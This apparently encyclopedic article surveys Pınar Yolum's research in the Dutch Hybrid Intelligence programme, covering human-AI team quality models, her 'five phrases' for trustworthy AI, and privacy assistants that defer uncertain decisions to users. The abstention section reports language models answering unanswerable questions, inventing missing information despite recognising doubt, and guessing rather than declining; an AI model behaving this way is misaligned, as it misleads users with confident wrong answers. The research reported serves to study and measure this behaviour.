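# Pınar Yolum in the Hybrid Intelligence consortium: trustworthy AI and personal agents that respect human values

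## The Hybrid Intelligence programme and Yolum's part in it

Pınar Yolum is Professor of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at Utrecht University and studies software that acts on people's behalf, especially software that helps them decide what to share and with whom. Yolum is also a member of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year Dutch research programme. *Hybrid intelligence* combines human and machine intelligence, with the aim of extending human abilities instead of replacing them.

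Yolum already studied trust in a doctoral thesis completed in June 2003 at North Carolina State University. The thesis examined how authority and trust emerge in referral networks, where participants find services by asking one another for recommendations. Yolum spent most of the next fifteen years at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and moved to the Netherlands in 2018. One of the Boğaziçi projects produced open-source software that detects privacy violations in online social networks, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Pinar Yolum Birbil*. Yolum has held a chair at Utrecht since 1 May 2023 and gave the inaugural lecture, *Daring to trust AI*, on 2 July 2024, according to *Prof. dr. P. Yolum Birbil*, an entry in the university's catalogue of professors. Yolum works in Utrecht's Responsible AI group.

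### Agents and the values they serve

An *agent*, in this field, is software that makes decisions and acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. Suppose Anna wants to post a photo of a birthday dinner. Her agent could choose the audience based on what she has shared before. But Ben is also in the photo, and his agent has a record that he keeps family evenings away from colleagues. When the two agents have to decide the audience together, they form a *multiagent system*, a group of interacting agents that often represent different people.

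A *value-aligned* agent makes decisions that reflect the values of the people it serves. This is harder than following instructions. In the dinner photo example, Anna has never written down a rule for birthday dinners, so the agent has to infer one from past cases and may get it wrong. Even an agent that matches Anna's values perfectly can still harm Ben.

### The programme and its four research lines

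The Dutch research council NWO awarded the project nearly €20 million in August 2019, according to the University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019). The grant comes from Gravitation, a scheme that funds university consortia for ten years with money from the Dutch education ministry. Six programmes received about €113 million in total in that round, according to TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019).

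Hybrid Intelligence runs until 2029 under Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam. The other founding universities are the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*.

The programme began as a dissent from predictions by prominent researchers in the late 2010s that AI would soon make radiologists and drivers redundant. In *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, van Harmelen called this the "replacement modus" and objected that it was socially unattractive and poor science. Van Harmelen argued that human and artificial intelligence will probably differ as much as the flight of birds differs from that of aeroplanes, so one is a poor substitute for the other. The analogy illustrates the difference well, but it doesn't establish that combining the two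 is beneficial. That has to be shown for each task.

Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, turned the idea into a research plan. Their definition has a demanding final clause: the combination should achieve goals that neither humans nor machines could reach alone. A person with a handy app would not qualify. They then divided the work into four lines, each with its own question:

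- *Collaborative*: how can AI systems work in synergy with people? One requirement is a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend.
- *Adaptive*: how can these systems learn from people and their surroundings, and adjust to them? Akata and colleagues point to a tension here, since a system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe and harder to explain.
- *Responsible*: how can developers ensure that the systems behave ethically? This covers both the ethics of the design process and machines that themselves reason about norms and values, with privacy as one of the values named.
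- *Explainable*: how can AI systems and people share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies?

One case from the consortium concerns a robotic microscope for microsurgery that the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam bought in 2020. Two years later the surgeon Dalibor Vasilic complained, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it," in a conversation that van Harmelen quotes in *Hybrid Intelligence*. The microscope had no model of the surgeon's plan, so it could not anticipate the next step.

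The other case concerns explanation. In Groningen, Bart Verheij and the doctoral student Cor Steging generated data from a rule of Dutch law on compensation for damages and trained a machine-learning model on it. The University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) reports that the model mostly gave the right answers but had not learned the rule, a failure that checking the answers alone would not have revealed.

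Yolum is not among the research agenda's 26 authors, three of whom gave Utrecht as their university (Frank Dignum, Henry Prakken and Linda van der Gaag). The programme's founding questions are therefore the consortium's rather than hers.

It is unclear whether the programme is still organised into the four lines. VU Amsterdam, the coordinating university, presents them as current on its page *Hybrid Intelligence*. A partner's page, Cultural AI's *Hybrid Intelligence*, refers to the "original organisation" into four lines, which suggests a later rearrangement, but it gives no new division. It seems safest to treat the lines as four research questions, however the programme is now organised.

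The programme is in its seventh year in 2026. About halfway through, van Harmelen counted some 50 faculty members at seven universities. A first cohort of 30 doctoral students and postdocs started between 2020 and 2023, and a second of 20 was to run from 2023 to 2026. The centre planned 25 more appointments for 2025 to 2028, almost to the end of the grant.

### What Yolum does in it

Utrecht University's *Academic staff* describes Yolum as a member of the centre and does not credit Yolum with leading any of its research lines. The most visible office Yolum has held in this field is that of program chair of the 2024 conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which Utrecht University includes among Yolum's professional activities. The consortium started that conference itself. The first edition took place in Amsterdam, and later ones followed in Munich, Malmö and Pisa, as van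 Harmelen recounts in VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*

Yolum also supervised Emre Erdogan's doctoral research on computational theory of mind, a project that Utrecht shared with Groningen and with Umeå in Sweden. Her documented role otherwise consists of joint papers. Two from 2024 show how the collaboration works in practice, and neither is about privacy.

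### What makes a good team of people and machines?

Engineers judge a product with a *quality model*, a list of the characteristics it should have and ways of measuring them. Hybrid intelligence had no such model. Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) tried to draft one in *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*. Yolum, the last of the seven authors, works in the same Utrecht group as Davide Dell'Anna. The other five are at Delft and Groningen.

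Their starting point was the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire for human teams. It breaks good teamwork down into 22 properties, such as whether everyone knows who is on the team and whether members need each other to get the work done. In May 2023 the team brought together 50 researchers who worked on hybrid intelligence. In groups of three or four, they discussed for about two and a half hours how these properties apply to four teams:

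- people and robots running a warehouse;
- a viewer and a recommender system such as Netflix;
- a scientist and an AI research assistant;
- a shepherd and the shepherd's dogs.

The dogs were there as a comparison, a non-human partner with which people have a long record of working well.

Afterwards, fifteen people completed an optional online questionnaire on their own. Each answered a third of the survey, so five people judged each property. "At least 60% considered it important", which holds for all 22 properties, therefore means at least three of the five respondents.

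All five respondents agreed that twelve properties were important. Eight of these were also clear to everyone when one team member is a machine. Dell'Anna and colleagues derived seven quality attributes from these eight properties and the survey's measures of effectiveness.

| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Boundedness | Members know who is on the team and in which role, and can identify each other |
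| Interdependence | Members need each other, and rely on communication and coordination, to reach the goal |
| Competency | The team's skills cover the task, and members know each other's strengths and weaknesses |
| Purposefulness | The goal matters to the people involved, and members know what it is |
| Initiative | The team's structure lets members work independently and act unprompted |
| Normativity | Members know the team's norms and adjust their behaviour to them |
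| Effectiveness | Users are satisfied, the team improves over time, and members learn and grow |

Respondents gave the shepherd and his dogs an average of 4.4 out of 5 for interdependence, against 2.8 for the warehouse team, 2.6 for the viewer's and 2.0 for the scientist's. On whether the work itself gives trustworthy signs of how well members are doing, the shepherd's team scored 4.6 and each of the three AI teams scored 2.4. This is thin evidence, since it comes from five people who saw the teams in short videos, and Dell'Anna and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a definitive assessment. One respondent explained the low interdependence by saying that people can work without the AI while the AI cannot work alone. That explanation is much less convincing in 2026, when agents can complete long tasks unaided.

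Other properties did not transfer easily. It is unclear what it would mean to reward a program or to say that it puts in extra effort, and coaching caused similar trouble. Participants also asked whether a software update amounts to a change in team membership, since the interactions may change dramatically afterwards. Looking at human teams gives no obvious answer. Dell'Anna and colleagues concluded that a quality model has to allow for this asymmetry, with some attributes applying only to people and others only to machines.

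The model then needed a test on people who had not helped to build it. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026), which Yolum also co-authored, reports a test run through three competitions, at HHAI 2024, at a conference on multiagent systems and at a consortium meeting. Fifty-seven people in 24 small teams took part. Each team wrote one story in which a human-AI team succeeds because it has some of the attributes and one in which it fails because it lacks them. They chose among settings such as medical diagnosis and cybersecurity, and produced 48 scenarios in all. The writers then rated how strongly each of 16 finer-grained attributes had affected the outcome, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

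Mutual dependency had the highest average in the stories of failure, at 3.96. The trouble was often an imbalance, with people relying on the AI without checking it. Autonomy had the lowest average in the stories of success, at 2.40, and rose to 3.24 in the stories of failure. The story writers mostly took "autonomy" to mean the AI's autonomy and paid little attention to how much the team left its human members. This is probably the paper's most useful finding for a programme meant to extend human abilities, and Dell'Anna and colleagues advise designers to guard against overlooking human autonomy in this way.

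Their broader conclusion, that all the attributes are relevant, has weaker support. They count an attribute as relevant if its average rating exceeds 1, and a single team's rating of 2 is enough to push it above that. The rules also required every team to build its story around at least one attribute. More than half of the participants said they were very or extremely familiar with hybrid intelligence, and some may have taken part in the 2023 study as well. Above all, the scenarios are invented. They show that people can use the vocabulary to think about a design, but nobody has yet measured whether real teams with these attributes perform better. Dell'Anna and colleagues plan studies in which the participants are members of the human-AI team.

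A newer project also deals with measurement. Chiara Natali, a postdoctoral researcher at VU Amsterdam and Utrecht, describes in her profile, *Chiara Natali*, three years of work with Dell'Anna and others on defining and assessing the "HI-ness" of a system, including metrics and reusable design patterns. Starting such a project in 2026 suggests that the consortium still considers it an open question what counts as hybrid intelligence.

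### Support for people with diabetes

People with type II diabetes can often limit the disease by changing how they eat and exercise. Many apps try to help, mostly by focusing on the patient alone. Dudzik, van der Waa and colleagues (2024), in *Viewpoint*, argued that this focus is too narrow because the patient's progress also depends on doctors, coaches and family. The article has 15 authors, including Yolum, Erdogan and Dell'Anna, and grew out of a collaboration with the Dutch research organisation TNO and a second Gravitation programme, on the ethics of disruptive technology.

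The argument draws on three four-hour design sessions with two general practitioners, two lifestyle coaches, three diabetes researchers, four representatives of healthcare IT companies and two interaction designers. Four researchers in human-AI interaction guided the discussion. The participants described patients who lose interest once the novelty wears off, and products that assume more digital skill than patients have. Doctors have no time to follow a literature that grew by roughly 15,000 publications in 2022. The parties also have different goals. For example, a healthcare provider may want to cut costs while a doctor wants to save time.

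The system that Dudzik and colleagues propose would talk with patients and adapt its language and advice to each of them. It would model each patient's motives and obstacles, and update that model through questions and observation. It would also compare what the patient and the doctor each believe and want, to detect misunderstandings or conflicting aims during a consultation. The software would support the doctor's advice rather than compete with it, by providing timely information about the particular patient from a continually updated knowledge graph, a structured store of medical facts and their relations.

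Dudzik and colleagues don't assign each of these parts to one of the four research lines, but the connections are fairly clear. Work on collaboration would contribute the theory of mind and the methods for keeping all parties involved, while work on adaptation would contribute the changing conversation and patient model. Work on responsibility would address the sensitive data and the risk of a language model generating false medical information. Work on explanation would address the same risk, because someone has to be able to see why the system gave a piece of advice.

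No patients took part in the sessions. Dudzik and colleagues call this a major limitation, and it conflicts with their own call for developers to include everyone concerned. They also had no system to test, so the proposal remains an argument about what to build.

Around 2025 van Harmelen still presented diabetes support as one of the programme's applications, and suggested that such a system could explain a professional's advice more clearly to the patient, according to VU Amsterdam. In 2025 Erdogan, Dignum, Verbrugge and Yolum separately published work on one component, a computational theory of mind for hybrid intelligence, according to Utrecht University's list of Yolum's publications.

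## What Yolum says AI must do to be trusted

Yolum's inaugural lecture of July 2024, *Daring to Trust AI*, is a better guide to what she herself would ask of an AI system than the quality model or the diabetes proposal, which have many authors. Yolum (2024) began with systems that embarrass the field, such as chatbots that reproduce hate speech and recruitment software that favours men. She pointed out that these failures come from the same techniques that impress everybody.

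She considered four explanations. People sometimes use AI for the wrong purpose, and they often have no training in using it, although driving a car requires a licence. Yolum thought the training data, which many people blame, was only partly responsible, because people also meet prejudice every day and something stops them from learning to discriminate. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since plenty of people do learn to discriminate. She mostly blamed the techniques, which compute faster than people but lack the checks and balances that people apply to their own decisions.

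### Trust instead of "golden properties"

Yolum proposed aiming for AI that people can trust, taking parts of what she called the "golden properties". These are the usual demands that AI be accountable, transparent, fair, explainable and ethical. She considered it unrealistic to require all of them at once, and argued that people expect AI to be flawless even though they put up with opaque institutions, unethical people and an unfair world.

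For Yolum, trust comes in degrees and involves an action. Anna may feel confident about her agent, but she trusts it only once she lets it choose the audience for a photo. Trusting also means "taking a risk for the benefit that it will bring", so a trustworthy system can still make mistakes, as long as it behaves in ways that make the risk worth taking.

This definition suits a user who chooses to rely on a system, but not people who are judged by somebody else's system. Yolum mentioned the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused many parents with immigrant backgrounds of fraud, allegedly with the help of software. Those parents never decided to trust the software, but they needed fair treatment and someone to hold accountable, so the golden properties still matter in such cases. The objection applies less to Yolum's own research, which mostly concerns software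 that serves its user.

### The five phrases

Yolum then asked for AI systems that can say five phrases, both to people and to each other. Each phrase should show a quality that makes the system more trustworthy. Her examples came from the privacy assistants she and her students have built.

- "I don't know" shows competence. A photo taken outdoors looks public, but the baby in it suggests that it is private. An assistant that can't tell which matters more should leave the choice to its user.
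- "Here is why" shows willingness to collaborate. The assistant tells the user which topics in a photo made it seem private. The details of the computation would probably be too much for most users.
- "I got this" shows autonomy, used responsibly. A doctor may ask about a patient's health but not about the patient's salary. An assistant that recognises the setting can share the one and withhold the other without instructions.
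- "Fair enough" shows empathy. Anna wants to post a party photo and Ben doesn't want to appear in it. Her assistant should be able to see his point and give way.
- "With all due respect" shows integrity. A user who neither knows nor cares much about privacy is about to share something harmful, and the assistant refuses to go along, which is an odd thing for a mere helper to do.

Some of the golden properties reappear here as phrases. "Here is why" is a form of explainability, and "With all due respect" requires ethical judgement. But each phrase belongs to a particular moment in an interaction, which makes it easier to check. It is hard to establish whether a system "is transparent", but researchers can ask users whether an explanation helped them.

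A system can easily say "I don't know" whether or not it is likely to be wrong, so the phrase is useful only if the system says it in the cases it would get wrong. Yolum's wording covers this, because she asks for systems that reflect *accurately* on what they know. She left open whether people would still need explanations from a system they already trusted, or whether they have to trust it before they will accept its explanations.

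In the keynote *Operationalizing Trust for Human-AI Collaboration*, given in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 10 October 2025, Yolum (2025) said that accountability, transparency and fairness are important but do not specify for developers how AI should behave towards people. She argued that agents need skills such as empathy, self-reflection and social awareness, and that researchers have to find ways to represent and measure these in computational models. Empathy and self-reflection correspond fairly closely to "Fair enough" and "I don't know". The speaker's biography for the keynote also lists Yolum as a member of the Hybrid Intelligence consortium's executive board.

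### Employee or teammate?

In the Utrecht University interview *AI as a reliable companion*, Yolum described the relationship she wants between people and AI. The interview is undated but accompanied her nomination for the 2026 Agnites Vrolik Award (Utrecht University, *These are the nominees for the Agnites Vrolik Award 2026*). She said nobody would accept a teammate who simply answered every question. People expect colleagues to warn them of problems and to admit when they don't know something. In her view, AI should likewise supplement people without replacing them or taking over their tasks. She said people now use it as a "super powerful answer machine", and she also blamed users for relying on it blindly.

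In 2024 she had used a different comparison. According to Utrecht University's *"I don't know," says the trustworthy algorithm*, she imagined future AI as a trustworthy employee to whom people delegate tasks. Such an employee does take over the task, but the two comparisons are compatible if people choose what to delegate and the system returns the cases it is unsure about. Yolum seems to have roughly this in mind.

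Along with the employee comparison, Yolum objected in the lecture to the current practice of letting AI do the work and having people "superficially" check its decisions afterwards because it makes mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives good reasons to share her doubts. Reviewers may accept a wrong recommendation because the system seems authoritative, and they become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs. They may also interfere with tasks that the AI already does better. If the AI hands over only the cases it is uncertain about, people can concentrate on those, but nobody checks the cases in which it is confident and wrong.

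In an interview with Vlek (2024), *A human should decide*, Yolum's consortium colleague Rineke Verbrugge accepts that AI is very good at analysing MRI scans. But Verbrugge, a professor of logic and cognition at Groningen who co-founded the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, thinks a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death, because preserving human norms and values requires human involvement. Her rule depends on the stakes, whereas "I don't know" depends on the system's uncertainty, so under her rule a doctor would decide even when the AI is certain about a scan. Yolum's lecture doesn't propose such a rule, but it allows for one because it treats the choice of where to use AI as a political decision.

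### Who should control AI?

Yolum compares this political decision to car dependence. Societies chose arrangements in which people in some places have to drive to buy bread, while people in others can go weeks without getting into a car. Research also depends on such choices. She said in 2024 that most computer science funding comes from industry, which wants to collect and process data and so sees little benefit in helping people protect their privacy. She hoped for more public funding.

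By 2026 she went much further, arguing that governments should take AI over from Big Tech, that access to AI should be a right comparable to the right to education, and that a Ministry for AI "would be a beautiful start". She said large technology companies want to make as much money as possible, partly by employing fewer people, and that this is why AI systems are built to answer as fast as possible. Meanwhile, AI could bring medical knowledge to places without good care. She was just as critical of treating technology as the solution to everything. An app that warns women when an attacker is nearby is useful, she said, but does nothing about the social structure behind femicide.

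Yolum's point about incentives is plausible, and the publicly funded Hybrid Intelligence programme is a small example of the research she wants more of. Her case for government control is less developed. She gave no figures on funding and did not explain how a transfer from companies to governments would work. Public bodies were responsible for the benefits scandal, so public control alone doesn't make a system trustworthy. Government control could also undermine her hope that AI can act as a neutral party between political opponents, because people who distrust each other's sources may not trust a system that a ministry runs.

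### Do AI systems answer arbitrarily when they are unsure?

In the lecture, Yolum said that a system that is uncertain between two options can pick one "somewhat arbitrarily" instead of reporting the uncertainty. She put it more strongly in the 2026 interview, saying that if no fitting answer is available, the system chooses "blindly, at random". This makes two claims, one about behaviour (systems answer when they shouldn't) and one about what happens inside them (they choose at random), and the evidence on the two is quite different.

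Two papers supported the claim about behaviour. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer or lack essential information. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The models often answered anyway, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often invented the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning steps. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still fail to abstain.

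A system that registers a problem and answers anyway is unreliable, but its decision to answer isn't random. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured how confident each model was in its choice. Then they asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted which questions each model would decline far better than the questions' difficulty or subject did. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they strengthened this activity and more when they weakened it. This is strong evidence that models don't decide "at random" whether to answer, at least when they have explicit permission to decline.

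A model that uses its confidence may still use it badly, partly because of how it is tested. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, explains that if a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a guess can never score worse than an abstention, so the test rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues had proposed telling the model the penalty for a mistake. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure.

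Moon tried this on twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were using the phrase largely without applying the condition attached to it. Yolum's list of phrases doesn't address this problem, because a system can say "I don't know" very often without judging its own knowledge any better. Larger models do respond to the threshold. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as it rose, although at 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

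The best models have improved considerably since the lecture. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, found that even the best ones scored only slightly above 0 on a test of difficult factual questions. The scale runs from -100 to 100 with no penalty for abstaining, so these models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reported a top score of 54, after the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

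Models still differ greatly in how they handle ignorance. The results for two of the leaders imply roughly the following outcomes per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 70% of the time rather than declining to answer. The figure is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Yolum's complaint that AI cannot say "I don't know" is therefore out of date as a general description, though it still fits some very capable models. These tests also use factual questions with known answers. Recognizing uncertainty about whether Ben would mind a photo is a different skill, which a high score here doesn't establish.

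### Do people and AI complement each other?

In Yolum's view of teamwork, people and AI are good at different things, so they achieve more together. The programme's definition of hybrid intelligence includes a similar requirement. Researchers distinguish two ways of meeting it. In *augmentation*, a person with AI does better than the person alone. In *synergy*, the pair does better than either one alone.

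Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone (augmentation) by 0.64 standard deviations, measured as Hedges' g. They did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone (synergy), falling 0.23 short of whichever was better.

Much depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds in photos with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In more than 95% of the systems the human made the final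 decision, so the study mostly describes the arrangement that Yolum objects to. It also shows how Verbrugge's rule might reduce accuracy wherever the AI is stronger, although accuracy was never her only reason for the rule.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to find the studies and extract data from 420 papers. They found the same pattern: human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments had also tested the AI alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small.

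Averages like these include some real successes. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which an optimisation algorithm, a language model and a person decided in turn how much stock to order. The full chain scored about 10% higher than the better of two shorter chains, one without the person and one without the language model. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancel out. This is complementarity in Yolum's sense, but it came from pooling many judgements rather than from one person working with one assistant.

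Humans and AI can thus complement each other, but this is far from automatic, and Yolum's general statement that they supplement each other is too optimistic about most systems so far. Her remedy has somewhat better support. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that explained itself, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways. A system that decides the clear cases and returns the doubtful ones to people also divides the labour, but by case rather than by part of the task, and it works only if the system can tell which cases are doubtful.

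## How a privacy assistant decides, defers or overrides its user

This division of labour is hard to apply to privacy, because people are often unsure what they want to keep private. In her inaugural lecture, Yolum described how people accept jargon-filled consent windows on websites without reading them. On social media, they want to share things but also keep private moments from the wrong people, and thinking through the consequences of every post takes time. They say they are very concerned about privacy but then disclose more than they said they would, a pattern known as the *privacy paradox*. What counts as private also differs between people, changes over time and depends on the audience.

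The simplest assistant would ask its user for rules. A rule such as "pictures of babies are private" is easy to apply, but "pictures that reveal my location are private" is much harder, because a landmark, a companion or a combination of local flowers and tiles can give the place away. An early assistant by Yolum and her students used knowledge about the world to draw conclusions from such clues. But if the privacy paradox is real, stated rules won't match what people do, so the researchers turned to learning from what people actually share.

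If people share more than they want to, an assistant that copies their behaviour will repeat their mistakes. But someone who worries about privacy in general may have good reasons to post a particular photo, and the assistant can't tell from behaviour alone whether the post was a mistake.

### Deferring when the evidence is thin

Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions*, presented PURE, an assistant that labels a photo private or public, or else hands the decision back to its user. The handing back is called *deferral*. PURE works as follows:

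1. A neural network with earlier training in general image recognition extracts visual features from the photo.
2. A new final layer turns these features into two positive numbers, the evidence that the photo is private (p) and the evidence that it is public (q).
3. Subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with incomplete evidence, converts the two numbers into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.
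4. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold that the user has set, the user decides. Otherwise PURE applies the label with more evidence.

The conversion in step 3 uses three formulas, whose results always add up to 1:

- belief that the photo is private = p / (p + q + 2)
- disbelief = q / (p + q + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (p + q + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence, and it shrinks as evidence of either kind accumulates. The example below applies a threshold of 0.7 to three photos. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

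| Anna's photo | p | q | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in a bath | 17 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Private |
| First party photo PURE has processed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | Anna decides |
| Baby in a park | 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | PURE decides, at even odds |

The last row is a problem because the formula only measures a lack of evidence, while the evidence here is plentiful but contradictory, as in Yolum's example of the baby photographed outdoors. Training partly compensates by penalising the network for producing evidence for the wrong label. If people disagree about a certain kind of photo, the network should therefore learn to produce little evidence either way. PURE's mistakes did tend to have higher uncertainty than its correct answers.

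Aycı and colleagues trained PURE on 27,000 images and tested it on 5,000, all from PicAlert, a collection of Flickr photos from 2010 labelled by 81 outside viewers. They counted a photo as private if at least one viewer had called it private. PURE's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with the most cautious of a photo's several viewers, whose label may not match what the owner wanted.

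When PURE decided every photo, it was right 89% of the time. Its accuracy on the remaining photos was 92% when it deferred the most uncertain 10%, 95% when it deferred a quarter, and 99% when it deferred three quarters. No users took part to decide the deferred photos.

Setting aside a quarter of the photos raised PURE's accuracy from 89% to 95%, so it must have been wrong on roughly 30% of that quarter, not on most of it as Aycı and colleagues conclude. Deferral is still useful because that quarter contains about two thirds of all the mistakes. A rival method that averages five separately trained networks did about as well as PURE at a similar rate of deferral, reaching 93% accuracy while keeping 88% of the photos.

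The results on personalisation are more interesting, I think it is fair to say, than the headline accuracy.

 

A user can tell PURE that exposing a private photo is ten times as bad as hiding a public one. With that setting, PURE correctly identified 91% of private photos, up from 86%, and 89% of public photos, down from 92%. Aycı and colleagues also fine-tuned PURE on labels from each of the three people who had labelled the most images. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of images PURE deferred on fell from 30–34% to 19–22%. Fine-tuning on other people's labels helped much less, which supports Yolum's view that privacy is personal. However, Aycı and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these three people, so PURE may have become more confident but no more accurate.

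PURE also has no notion of an audience. It can't represent that Ben is happy for friends to see a photo but not colleagues.

### Explaining a decision by topic

In *PEAK*, Ayci, Özgür and colleagues (2023) built an assistant that uses a photo's topics to explain why it labelled the photo private or public. An image-recognition service attaches 20 tags to each photo, and an algorithm groups tags that often occur together into 20 topics, which the researchers named by hand ("Child", "Nature", "Business"). A separate model predicts the label from these topics with 88% accuracy, and another calculation estimates how strongly each topic pushed the prediction towards private or public.

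Showing all 20 contributions would overwhelm most people, so PEAK chooses among four types of explanation:

- *Dominant*: one topic supplies more than 70% of the total push.
- *Opposing*: topics push in both directions, with at least one substantial topic (20% or more) on each side.
- *Collaborative*: several topics together supply at least 80% in one direction.
- *Weak*: none of these patterns applies.

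In an opposing explanation, Anna might read that PEAK labelled her photo public because it relates to "Design", even though it also relates to "Child", which suggests private.

In an online study, 57 people rated such explanations, and the researchers excluded 12 who had missed the attention checks. On a five-point scale, the other 45 gave an average of 3.88 for sufficient detail, 3.62 for satisfaction and 3.80 for understanding why the photo had its label. Ratings were lower for private photos. Participants strongly agreed that the explanation was understandable in more than half of their answers about public photos, but in only around 30% of those about private ones. The average rating for understanding also dropped to 3.47 for opposing explanations. So people found the explanations least helpful in roughly the cases where they would need them most. The participants only rated explanations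 and made no sharing decisions, so it remains unknown whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

PEAK can also reduce the number of questions the user is asked. When PURE passed its uncertain photos to PEAK before asking the user, deferral fell from 34% to 23%, and accuracy on the decided photos barely changed (96.3% to 95.9%). PURE accepted PEAK's answer only for photos that PEAK labelled private on dominant or collaborative grounds, where it had proved reliable, so every additional decision made without the user was a decision not to share.

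### Deciding about unfamiliar devices

Photos come from the user, but sensors and cameras in shops, libraries and offices collect data from people who may encounter a given device only once, so an assistant can't learn which devices to trust. In *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions*, Kökciyan and Yolum (2022) proposed trusting contexts instead.

Their assistant groups written descriptions of past situations by similarity. It sorted 366 scenarios into four contexts, which broadly cover non-personal data such as room temperature, sensitive data such as faces used for identification, data collection with a stated benefit to the user, and data collection with little stated detail. It then counts how often the user allowed or refused collection in each context, and converts the counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For example, 44 permissions and 4 refusals give a belief of 0.73,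 a disbelief of 0.07 and an uncertainty of 0.20.

A new situation usually belongs to several contexts to different degrees. In one example, a department store detects whether people are present so that it can cut staff at quiet times, but doesn't tell them how long it keeps the data. The assistant assigned this situation 40% to the context of non-personal data, 36% to collection with little detail, and the rest to the other two contexts. It then calculated a weighted average of the user's trust in the four contexts, in which uncertainty counts partly in favour of sharing. One participant's score was 0.56, above the threshold of 0.5, so the assistant allowed collection. Another's was 0.45, so it refused. Both decisions matched what the participants had said they wanted.

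The assistant consults its user if one context makes up more than 50% of the situation and belief and disbelief in that context are close. This rule fills the gap in PURE's formula by responding to contradictory evidence. One scenario described library cameras that record everything for an unstated purpose, and 89% of it fell into the context with little stated detail. In that context, the second participant had 48 permissions and 101 refusals, which the assistant treated as conflicting. The assistant would have refused on its own, but it asked, and the participant allowed the recording.

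Kökciyan and Yolum tested the assistant on 25 survey participants with 14 scenarios each. This was too little data to learn from, so they gave it 250 decisions by other people with similar scores on a privacy-concerns questionnaire. The table shows the results for the setting that asked the most questions. Unlike PURE's figures, these include the cases that the user decided and count them as correct. The last column roughly estimates, from the published averages, what the same number of randomly chosen questions would have achieved.

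| Participants | Assistant alone | Questions (of 14) | With questions | With random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 who mostly allowed collection | 41% | 4.8 | 68% | 61% |
| 16 in between | 57% | 4.3 | 74% | 70% |
| 4 who mostly refused | 83% | 4.5 | 89% | 88% |

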